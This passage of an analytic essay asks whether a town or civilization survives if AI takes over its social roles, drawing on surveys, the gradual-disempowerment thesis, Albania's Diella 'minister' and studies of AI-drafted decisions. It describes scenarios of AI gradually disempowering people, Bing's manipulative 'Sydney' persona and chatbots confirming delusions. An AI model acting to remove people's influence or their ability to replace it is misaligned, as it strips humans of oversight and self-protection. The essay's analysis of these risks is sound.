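Whether the change was morally good or bad mattered in only two of the four cases. For the university it had a bigger effect on the answers (d = 0.96) than the change of purpose did, and for the physics paper a somewhat smaller one (0.62). For the band and the hedge trimmer it made no significant difference. Rose and colleagues also asked how well each change fitted the thing's true purpose, and in their statistical models for all four studies, this fit was the only direct cause of judgments about survival. On this account, people thought the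 Nazi turn ended the institute because they thought teaching Nazi ideology was not what a school is for. But in the band study, moral ratings still helped to predict the answers after the researchers had allowed for purpose, and some participants may have heard moral praise in the phrase "true purpose".

These results seem to support a role-based view, since the takeover town still has its baking and judging done. But most of the averages in the column for a kept purpose are near the middle of the scale, so keeping the purpose does not by itself persuade people that a thing has survived. The studies also include no story in which machines replace people, and it is unclear what participants would think a town is for. The takeover preserves the town's purpose if that purpose is to provide bread and settle disputes, but if a town is for people to run their lives together, the AI magistrate may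 be as far from that purpose as the weapons laboratory is from its own.

Other psychologists have studied how people see their own groups. In *Perceived collective continuity*, Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007) developed a questionnaire on this and ran two studies in two countries. They found that the sense of a continuing group has two main parts. The cultural part is seeing the group's norms and traditions as carrying on, and the historical part is seeing the different ages and events of its past as connected. The residents of the takeover town could easily keep both. They still have their festival, and the arrival of the AI could become one more chapter in the town's history, as the Conquest did for Gaimar's readers.

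According to Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025), a sense of continuity makes a group seem more real to its members and goes with higher collective self-esteem and well-being. A survey of 145 Spaniards fitted the same pattern, though a single survey can't show which causes which. If the feeling is comforting, residents might hold on to it even if nothing important has continued.

Members may also disagree so strongly about whether their group is still the same that it splits. *Identity groups, perceived group continuity, and schism* (2025) treats perceived persistence and schism as two central aspects of a society's shared identity. In the 1990s Sani and the psychologist Stephen Reicher studied the Church of England's decision to ordain women. Supporters thought the change was consistent with what the Church had always been. Some opponents believed a body with women priests was no longer the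 same Church, and several hundred clergy left. The two sides disagreed about an occupant condition, although both knew all the relevant facts about who would serve as priests.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked 2,357 American adults which roles they would object to handing to AI. Together, the participants rated 940 occupations. They rated each job twice, once for AI as it was then and once for an imagined AI that did the work better than a human and at a lower cost.

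The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with the AI of 2025, and 58 per cent when they imagined a better AI. So for many jobs, people objected to the AI's performance. For about 12 per cent of occupations, they found automation morally repugnant however good the AI might be.

The researchers measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64) and administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62). File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Switchboard operators were also near the bottom, at 2.52, but machines took over most of their work long ago, and people may find it easy to accept what has already happened. About 25 people rated each occupation, which is too few for small differences in the ranking to be reliable.

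Of the town's roles, the magistrate is clearly in the protected group. More surprisingly, SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) lists bakers, along with nuclear reactor operators, among the 42 per cent of occupations that people hesitated to automate even if the AI were better and cheaper. People found automation repugnant in only 12 per cent of occupations, which leaves roughly 30 per cent where they hesitated but didn't think it was wrong. They may like buying bread from a person, or they may have doubted that the imagined AI could be as good as described.

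Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* also describes jobs where public acceptance of AI doesn't match its technical ability. People reject AI as a school psychologist or fraud examiner even though it could do much of the work, and accept it as a cashier or conveyor operator before it can fully do the job.

Other research suggests that opposition is more stubborn. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents surveys in which most Americans who opposed AI said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. Their attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romance also correlated closely enough to suggest a single moral stance. But an earlier abstract of the same research, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most participants did not oppose using AI,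 so most people could still be open to persuasion even if most opponents are not. A single stance is harder to reconcile with the wide gap between answers about clergy and answers about file clerks, unless a general dislike of AI shifts a person's answers for every job without changing their order.

Most participants in all these studies had also yet to experience the situation they were asked about. Friis and Riley didn't ask people about their own jobs, and Riley has said that people may be less comfortable once automation starts. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) instead asked workers to rate 844 tasks by how much they wanted AI agents to do them. The occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for very little of one leading chatbot's use, so AI is not simply taking over the roles people want it to.

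The surveys show which takeovers people think would be wrong. To find out which roles only a human can fill, researchers would have to ask whether people would treat an AI's verdict as void, or a couple as still single if an AI had performed their wedding.

### How much such judgments should count

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this bears on metaphysics, and so do the three researchers who ran the study of purpose. Two of them think that when ordinary judgments about survival depend on purpose, they rest on superstition and should be ignored. An earlier experiment by Rose shows why. Participants read about a rock that supplied minerals to micro-organisms and was later either slightly dented or completely pulverized. Their judgments about whether the rock still existed depended on whether it still fed the micro-organisms, and the amount of damage made no detectable difference.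 Most philosophers would say that a pulverized rock no longer exists, even if it still feeds micro-organisms.

This is a good reason to distrust popular opinion about rocks, but a weaker one for schools and courts. Nobody made the rock for the micro-organisms, but people do found schools in order to teach. A school therefore has a real purpose, and it is reasonable to ask whether the school has survived losing it. People's attitudes also help to make a court what it is, which isn't true of a rock. If everyone in a town stopped treating the magistrate's orders as binding, the magistrate would soon have a title but no authority. On Lasagni's account, the unwritten practices and beliefs behind a group are among the facts that determine which changes it can survive, and a survey is one way to find out what those beliefs are.

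Such a survey would have to question the takeover town's own residents, though, because their beliefs help to hold it together. The participants in these studies had no ties to Bellshore, which is fictional, and answered after reading a few sentences, so their replies are evidence about how people use the word "same". Even the residents may think differently in the fiftieth year than in the first. Englishmen would have answered differently in 1086 and in the 1170s, and a count of opinions gives no reason to prefer either date.

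The link with approval is also a problem because persistence and value are separate questions, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants did not keep them apart. People who welcome an AI takeover will probably be more willing to say that the civilization survived it than people who dread it. If so, a poll would mostly measure how people feel about AI. Parfit might reply that this does little harm, because on his view being the "same" was never what mattered, and the participants were at least attending to things that do matter. This reply defends the participants' priorities, but it doesn't show that their answers are a guide to whether a civilization persists.

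Purpose is also harder to find in a civilization than in a school. A school has founders, and its purpose is often written in a charter. Nobody founded ancient Egypt for a particular purpose, and its farmers, priests and kings would probably have named different purposes for it. So even people who all judge survival by purpose can disagree about whether their civilization has survived, if they disagree about what it is for.

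## How far AI has taken over social roles

Most of the people in those surveys had to imagine AI in the jobs they rated. Researchers can partly measure how much AI has actually taken over by late 2026 by counting, but they have to know what to count. The theory of gradual disempowerment is the most detailed guide to this, because it explains why it would matter who does a society's work.

### Why institutions have served people

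In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems have always needed people to run them. A mine that kills too many miners, for example, runs short of workers. Simmel saw something similar in groups whose members depend on one another's work. No society has ever managed without human labour, so nobody has seen how institutions behave when they don't need it.

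In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. A nurse can buy coffee because farmers, dockers and baristas work for wages, and she can afford it because a hospital employs her. If AI does her job more cheaply, she loses her wages, and her taste in coffee has less effect on what farmers grow. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones, such as deciding what to calculate. AI can increasingly make those decisions too.

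AI can take over social roles even if no company wants that result. A firm that insists on human buyers and planners may lose to one that doesn't. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes also apply to human workers but mostly not to AI. Some of the damage can come before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to do all translation in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to translate, and an agency that expects the same has little reason to pay for her training.

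In culture, every idea has until now needed living people to carry it. This limited how harmful a successful idea could be, since a sect that told its followers to stop eating would soon have died out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could weaken this limit, because an idea could spread among them whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, a moody and sometimes manipulative character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

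Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers paid for schools to get a skilled workforce, and often had to extend political rights to raise large armies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

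This comparison is the argument's best historical evidence, but it is mixed. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for about fifty years and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found oil, so good institutions can apparently survive when a state needs its citizens' money less. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and can't run its hospitals without them, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its citizens at all.

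Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped depending on them. Companies can also spread a loss of human influence from one system to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and firms that profit from replacing people could do the same.

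### Alive, comfortable and without influence

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich, perhaps through dividends or state payments, but their influence over decisions shrinks towards zero. GDP might grow very fast while a growing share of it went to computing projects that no human had asked for. They compare this situation to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose nations have little influence over the states around them. In the more severe outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities.

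The paper is about influence and doesn't claim that a civilization ends when its people lose theirs, but it does give reason to doubt that the imagined takeover town could last. The example stipulates that all 1,000 residents are alive and well fed after fifty years. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, nothing in the town's economy would keep them that way, since neither the bakery's owners nor the tax office would need them. On a member-based view, the town persists while its people keep their ties, but losing their roles could later leave them without the means to live there.

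A role-based view has a similar problem. If residents lose their purchasing power along with their jobs, a baker's position has no purpose, whoever holds it, because residents can't afford bread and AI systems don't need it. The court might turn to disputes between AI companies, and the midwife's post might lapse. The roles that exist for the residents' sake could therefore disappear after AI takes them over.

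### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers, although workers have resisted new technology before. It cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect the process, so it is unlikely to be uniform across the world.

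The essay's title refers to a point at which people react to *expected* AI strongly enough to change how AI develops, possibly before the expected technology exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out false because people reacted to it. This would be the reverse of a bank run, in which customers' fear that the bank will fail makes it fail.

The essay also criticizes gradual scenarios for containing only feedback that makes things worse. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another and propose countermeasures such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. But they say very little about who would fight for these measures, or against whom, and the criticism is right on this point.

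The historical examples are less encouraging than they look. The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI, but at a time when studios still needed writers. A strike works only if employers need the strikers' work, and AI removes that need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. There is good reason to doubt that the change will be smooth, but much less reason to think that people could win back their roles after losing most of them. The essay allows that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

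### Tasks and occupations

"AI has taken over the magistrate's role" could describe four situations, any of which could occur without the others. AI might do one of a magistrate's tasks, such as summarizing the files. It might do most of the work of magistrates, so that a town employs far fewer of them. It might formally hold the office. Or a human magistrate might hold the office and sign judgments that AI has in effect decided.

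AI does some tasks in a great many jobs. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. These surveys measure how many people and firms use AI, not how much of their work it does. An accountant who asks a chatbot to polish an email every morning counts as a daily user, even though AI has taken over almost none of her role.

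AI has taken over tasks most extensively at the companies that build it, where it now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. The engineers still have their jobs, but they now mostly ask AI for code and check it, whereas writing code was once their main task. Whether they hold the same role as before depends on how much of that role was writing the code themselves.

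For whole occupations, there is a wide gap between what AI can do and what has happened to employment. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for the company's newest public model.

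Employment has changed much less, and mainly for the young. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in the total number of workers. AI may not be the cause everywhere, since a Canadian study found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

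If AI is part of the cause, it is keeping beginners out of these occupations without removing many of the people already in them. An occupation that stops admitting beginners can pass to AI as its last members retire, and a count of layoffs would not show the change. Kulveit and colleagues predicted something close to this when they wrote that people and firms would stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace.

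### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the best-known case of a government giving an office to AI, at least in name. Its National Agency for the Information Society launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports, however, that Diella did not appear in the presidential decree on the new cabinet. The decree instead made Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual minister. DW also reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, which is a written occupant condition that nobody has repealed. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*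 that Diella wasn't really part of the government.

Rama played a video of the avatar to parliament on 18 September. The video included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function," which summarizes the role-based view. Opposition members banged their desks, and the sitting ended after 25 minutes.

There has been little evidence by which to judge what Diella, Albania's AI minister, does. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot", and DW later quoted him as seeing no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not yet fully explained how.

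Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* cites a more favourable December analysis, in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the AI ministry had made decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the August report, unless the experts were crediting Albania's wider online procurement system.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They had charged the director and deputy director by August but had not indicted them, according to IntelliNews, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The case shows that Diella's title is a poor guide to who has power. Even if Diella did evaluate bids, the agency's staff would maintain the system and could alter it, and Rama would answer for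 it. Rama called Diella an "instrument" when he defended the project at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A minister, unlike an instrument, is supposed to be able to disagree with the prime minister.

A lesser-known part of Albania's plan is to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* lists the assistants' intended tasks, which include summarizing sessions the member has missed and suggesting responses during debates. The government expects them to be working by the end of 2026. No constitution forbids a member to read out what an assistant suggests. If many members do, AI could gain more influence over Albanian politics through these lawful officeholders than through the AI minister, which has no legal status.

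### Decisions that a person signs

A decision that AI makes and a person signs looks the same from outside as one the person made, so direct evidence of AI's role has to come from people's conversations with AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one step of a human rater's on a four-step scale.

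The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One of their examples involves the role of citizen, though they don't describe it that way. A woman cares about a local forest that developers want to clear. She is short of time, so she asks AI to write her comment for the public consultation, and the comment doesn't express what she thinks. The council receives it under her name and can't tell that it doesn't reflect her views.

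Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 0.018 per cent, or roughly one in 5,500, showed signs that people had actually acted against their own values through the AI. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

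About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which accounted for some 40 per cent of all use. So the risk was highest in an area left out of the imagined town's 100 roles. AI can write an old friend's messages to you, although friendship seemed hard for it to take over because it can't become the person you grew up next door to. If two old friends both send messages that AI composed, they still have a tie of some kind, and anyone who holds a member-based view would have to decide whether that tie is enough.

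Users approved of these conversations at a higher rate than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

These figures probably underestimate the harm the study was meant to measure, because it could detect regret only if a user came back and expressed it in the same conversation. They are an even poorer measure of how many decisions AI makes. Sharma and colleagues don't count willing deference as disempowerment, or the loss of a skill that someone no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. A mayor who happily signs every draft the AI writes would barely register in their data, although most of his role has passed to the AI. The study also covers only consumer accounts, and a ministry or court would probably use a different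 kind.

Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first against other people who use AI, and only later against AI acting alone. If they are right, AI will usually make many of the decisions in a role before anyone thinks of giving it the title. Albania, however, gave an AI the title before it made many of the decisions.

### How to tell that a role is passing to AI

All these figures concern who performs a function, and no such figure can be used to determine whether a society is still the same one. Most current figures are limited even as evidence of who performs a function, because they measure how much AI is used, and use can rise to 100 per cent while people still make every decision.

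Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure how far AI has replaced people across a whole society. In the economy, they would track labour's and AI's shares of GDP separately, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. In culture, they would track how much popular content people still create, and in politics the role of AI in courts, policing and lobbying. They also propose using the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand their laws. That seems a weak indicator, since tax codes were too complex for most readers long before AI. The share of public revenue that comes from people's work would be more useful, because it shows whether the state still needs them.

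For a single role, an observer needs signs that separate help from takeover. The table applies some to a town's magistrate who uses AI.

| What to track | The role is still hers | The role has largely passed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the AI's drafts | She rewrites some judgments and catches errors that testers have planted | She signs nearly all of them, planted errors included |
| Cases nobody foresaw | She decides what to do | She waits for the AI's proposal |
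| Newcomers | Young lawyers train for the post, and the town appoints some of them | Nobody trains for it |
| A week without AI | The court sits, but more slowly | The court closes |
| Power over the system | The town has rejected or replaced an AI system and could do so again | The town has that power only on paper, or not at all |

Planted errors help show whether a magistrate rarely changes the drafts because they are good or because she has stopped reading them. The week without AI tests whether she still has the skill to do the work herself. The other signs can miss the loss of that skill, since a person can hold a power for years after losing the ability to use it.

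The table omits formal titles because a government can award one while almost nothing else changes, as happened with Diella. It also omits headcounts because they may stay level for years after an occupation stops taking beginners.

A town could collect most of this information about its own court, but outsiders would find it much harder to collect it about a private company. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

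## Whether it is enough for people to live on without their roles

A society's survival doesn't determine how well its people live. France survived 1709, when cold and famine killed hundreds of thousands of its people. The community on St Kilda, a remote group of Scottish islands, ended in 1930 when its last 36 residents left for the mainland at their own request, but at least some of them had easier lives afterwards. So deciding whether the takeover town still exists won't settle whether its 1,000 residents live well there.

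If AI took over people's roles but left them healthy, well fed and safe, some philosophers would still say they had lost something essential. Others would point out that many people have always lived good lives without running anything. A few writers care more about the civilization than about its present members, and would accept AI as its successor.

### Social death

In *Genocide and Social Death*, Claudia Card (2003) argues that genocide differs from other mass murder because it destroys its victims' *social vitality*, the relationships within and between generations that give people an identity and their lives a meaning. She calls this loss *social death*, a term from Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Patterson called people born into that condition *natally alienated*, because they can neither build on what earlier generations made nor pass it on. Part of Card's account concerns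 people who survive, though the losses she describes came with murder and humiliation that a comfortable AI takeover would not involve.

The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust had not natally alienated Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived it. Card replied that it also matters whether individual survivors could stay connected to those traditions. Religious observance requires a family or a community, and many survivors had lost both. Some hidden children grew up as Christians and discovered only later, if ever, that they were Jewish. In her view, people who remember a way of life but can't take part in it have only the memory of social vitality.

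Card's reply is a problem for anyone who finds the role-based view comforting, because AI systems could maintain a country's law, medicine and music perfectly even if its people had lost their connection to all three.

The residents of the takeover town are far from complete social death by Card's standard, since they have their families, friends and festivals. A child born there would learn the town's language and songs, and could teach them to her own children. She would have much less chance to build on its law or medicine, because AI systems would do that. It is unclear how much this matters, because most people today never add anything to law or medicine either. But they usually know somebody who works in a court or a hospital, and their children might work in one.

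### Receiving instead of acting

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, describes a different loss, the weakening of moral agency. A moral agent acts on her own understanding of right and wrong and takes responsibility for what she does. A moral patient is a being that others can harm or benefit and have duties toward, but that does not set moral goals of its own. Adults are normally both, and Danaher treats agency and patiency as matters of degree. He compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise.

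Danaher argues that suppressing people's moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of our civilization, and that current trends in AI will suppress it. Losing one outlet for agency would matter little if people could put the effort into something else, as someone who no longer drives can, but he thinks the alternatives are disappearing too. People who lose their jobs to AI might turn to public life, but algorithms are taking over decisions there as well. An official who refuses someone welfare because a program flags possible fraud, and who can't follow or question its reasoning, does little more than approve the program's decision. People might then turn to their private lives, where software already picks their dates and prompts them to exercise.

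Danaher thinks a basic income would replace lost wages but would in some ways deny people's agency, because they would receive the money without producing anything of value. That seems too strong, since someone who lives on an inheritance hasn't earned it either, and she may use her free time to run for parliament. Her agency depends more on whether she still has anything important to decide.

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly or at least neutral, instead of destroying people, and that most people will give in to relying on it too much. The first holds in the takeover town as described. The second is less certain, because people could keep doing some things for themselves even where AI did them better.

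Danaher supports the premise about values with the Greek ideal of virtue, the rights of citizens in liberal states, and the long struggle to have slaves and women recognized as agents. These examples show that many societies value agency very highly, but a society could respond to AI by changing what it values.

### A catastrophe without deaths

Some writers on AI risk go further and count the permanent disempowerment of living people as an existential catastrophe, as they do extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a possible future by three features: whether humans survive, how much civilizational capacity remains, and how much meaningful influence people have. In the takeover town, people would survive and civilizational capacity would remain very high, but people would have little meaningful influence.

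On this definition, a catastrophe requires that people have little influence and have permanently lost every realistic way to regain it. A town where AI has taken over people's roles would not qualify if its residents could still dismiss the AI magistrate.

KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, adds in a 2026 essay that such a loss could be hard to see because people would still sign and approve everything. By the time a person clicks "confirm", AI may have defined the problem, selected the evidence and ranked the options. KunYuan calls the end of this process "subjecthood death" and argues that its early form already exists. This claim is plausible for some offices, but the essay supports it mostly with general descriptions of schools, firms and governments.

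A sceptic could doubt that ordinary people ever had much influence. A French peasant in 1400 had almost no say in where his civilization was going, and few people would call his whole life a catastrophe for that reason. Perhaps the residents of the takeover town have lost something that only kings and ministers used to have. But the peasant's lord needed his labour, and sometimes had to give way when enough peasants refused to work. The peasant's rulers also grew old, fell ill and had children, so they had some idea of what it would be like to live with their decisions. AI rulers might not need people's labour or have that experience of human life.

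*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that calling disempowerment existential involves value judgments about which kinds of influence matter. Anyone who classifies it this way has to assume that steering civilization is a large part of what makes humanity's future valuable, so the classification doesn't prove that a comfortable life without influence is a bad one.

### Living well without running anything

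A six-year-old belongs fully to her town without having a job. So does a retired baker, and so did the gentleman who lived on rent from his property and never did paid work. If these people can have good lives, it is hard to see why the takeover town's residents can't.

But each comparison leaves out a role. The child will probably have one later, and the baker had one for forty years. In England, the gentleman was often a justice of the peace, and he chose who worked his land. Leisured Athenians sat on juries and voted in the assembly, which for Aristotle was what made them citizens.

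A better example is an adult with a severe lifelong disability who has never held a job or an office and never will. She belongs to her town as much as anyone, and most people would be appalled to hear otherwise. Her case shows that one person can belong and live well without any of the 100 roles. But she lives among people who do hold roles, and some of them speak up for her when a service fails, so her case doesn't show that everyone could live this way at once.

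Danaher (2019) later defended something close to the life he had warned about. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* proposes that people leave production, science and the relief of suffering largely to machines, and spend their time with family and friends and on games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments that come with games are still real.

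On this definition, many crafts are already close to games. Nobody needs a blacksmith to forge a sword by hand. Danaher argues that if smiths no longer had to sell their swords, they could give all their attention to making them well. He also defends plain idleness, because people who don't need an employer's approval are freer to live as they choose. He notes that in basic income experiments so far, recipients have not become idle. But they lived in societies where most people still had jobs, so these experiments can't show what would happen in a town where nobody did.

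Danaher argues in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* that people can't easily become useless in every respect, because they keep finding new things to do and value some of them for more than their results. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, but people still train for years and enjoy tournaments. Similarly, few people would drop a friend because a machine gave better advice.

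Care is a harder case because its results matter so much. Danaher suggests that if self-driving cars prove much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and that the same reasoning could apply to many other activities. It could apply to a father who wants to nurse his sick daughter when an AI nurse would be less likely to give her the wrong dose. He could still hold her hand and read to her. But if AI does each practical task better, more of what parents do for their children becomes optional, and caring for people is meaningful partly because they need it.

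Danaher's defence also does not cover a complete takeover. He expects people without jobs to have more time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome had. In the takeover town, AI holds the political offices too. A resident could still join a debating society, but its votes would decide nothing. Danaher gives good reasons to think that people can do without being bakers or clerks, but much weaker reasons to think they can do without a council.

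### Status and being needed

A former magistrate who misses her work may miss deciding cases well, or people standing up when she entered the room. If she mainly misses the deference, her complaint against the AI takeover is weaker, since a town has no duty to keep some residents feeling superior to others.

Some philosophers think status matters a great deal to people. Robert Nozick argued that self-esteem almost always comes from comparing oneself with others. Robert Sparrow worries that if people enhance their bodies or minds with technology, each generation will soon look outdated beside the next. In Danaher's retelling, someone might live to 1,000 and spend 950 of those years obsolete in everyone else's eyes.

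Danaher replies that losing to a machine is different from losing to a neighbour. He compares a factory that dismisses half its workers for poor performance with one that closes because nobody wants its product any more. The dismissals are likely to leave bitterness among the workers, while the closure gives them a reason to stick together. So if people valued their roles only for status, a takeover that removed everyone's role at once should hurt much less than an ordinary dismissal.

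Marienthal is some evidence against this. The whole mill closed and most people still gave up, though poverty was probably part of the reason. Housework seems to have protected the women there even though it carried little prestige, which suggests that people benefit from being needed, even without being admired.

Games could probably supply a lot of status. Danaher concedes that people in a world of games would still compete for fame, and the town's best chess player might be more famous than its old magistrate was. But chess can't replace the magistrate's power. Jury service brings hardly any prestige, and many people try to get out of it, but it protects defendants from the state. The status objection therefore answers people who simply miss their titles, but not residents who want to know what they can do if the AI court starts to treat them badly.

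### Can dependants protect themselves?

People who produce nothing, hold no office and command no police have few ways to insist on good treatment. This is the main weakness in the case for a life without roles, because every pleasure of that life depends on somebody continuing to provide food, housing and safety.

Powerless groups sometimes receive protection even though they cannot vote or strike. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly. But such goodwill is unreliable. In the late twentieth century most of Britain's laying hens lived in cages, because cages made eggs cheaper. Children are generally safer, since most parents love them and other adults can step in when parents fail, but nobody in the takeover town would have the power to step in if the AIs failed the residents.

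One remedy is for residents to own the town's AI systems, so that they live on income from their own property and not on charity. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects that robots will become better than humans at almost all tasks, though perhaps only after centuries, and that almost all pay for work will then go to the robots "or their owners". But a property right gives its owner little protection unless a court enforces it, and the AI systems run the town's court.

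Engineers might also build AI that cares about the residents and can't stop caring. The residents' safety would then depend on the engineers having understood what was good for the residents, and on nobody changing the system later. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. If the AI couldn't change on its own, this objection would not apply to it, but it would apply to anyone who could reprogram it.

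A comfortable life could still have value while it lasts. To protect themselves from a bad government, the residents would need a few particular powers, such as the power to replace the AI systems, and enough knowledge to use them. They wouldn't need to keep all 100 roles, since baking bread, for example, would do little to protect them. A town that kept the necessary powers and knowledge could let AI do nearly all the work, and Danaher's life of games would be much safer there.

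### AI as heirs

Some people value other things above the residents' comfort and power. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and the economist Robin Hanson used the phrase in his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). Hanson argues that computing has progressed more than other technologies partly because people didn't much fear it, and he regrets the calls for strong regulation.

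He mainly argues that AI systems are "literally our descendants" rather than rivals from outside. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticizes this passage. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks fighting AI for being strange is a huge evolutionary mistake.

This argument has two problems. Instincts for protecting children evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and AI systems carry nobody's. Even if natural selection did favour helping AI systems, people would not be obliged to help them. A couple who decide not to have children are making an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but they aren't doing anything wrong.

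In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson relies more on culture. He suggests that even a novel can be its author's descendant, since it resembles her and may lead others to write similar ones. He says the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most from you, most need your help, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI will do well by these standards because it is inheriting almost everything it can from human culture.

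AI seems to meet the first and last standards. But systems capable of running a civilization would hardly need our help, and Hanson's critics worry that they might harm our other descendants. If AI left human children without land or food, that would count against it by Hanson's own standards.

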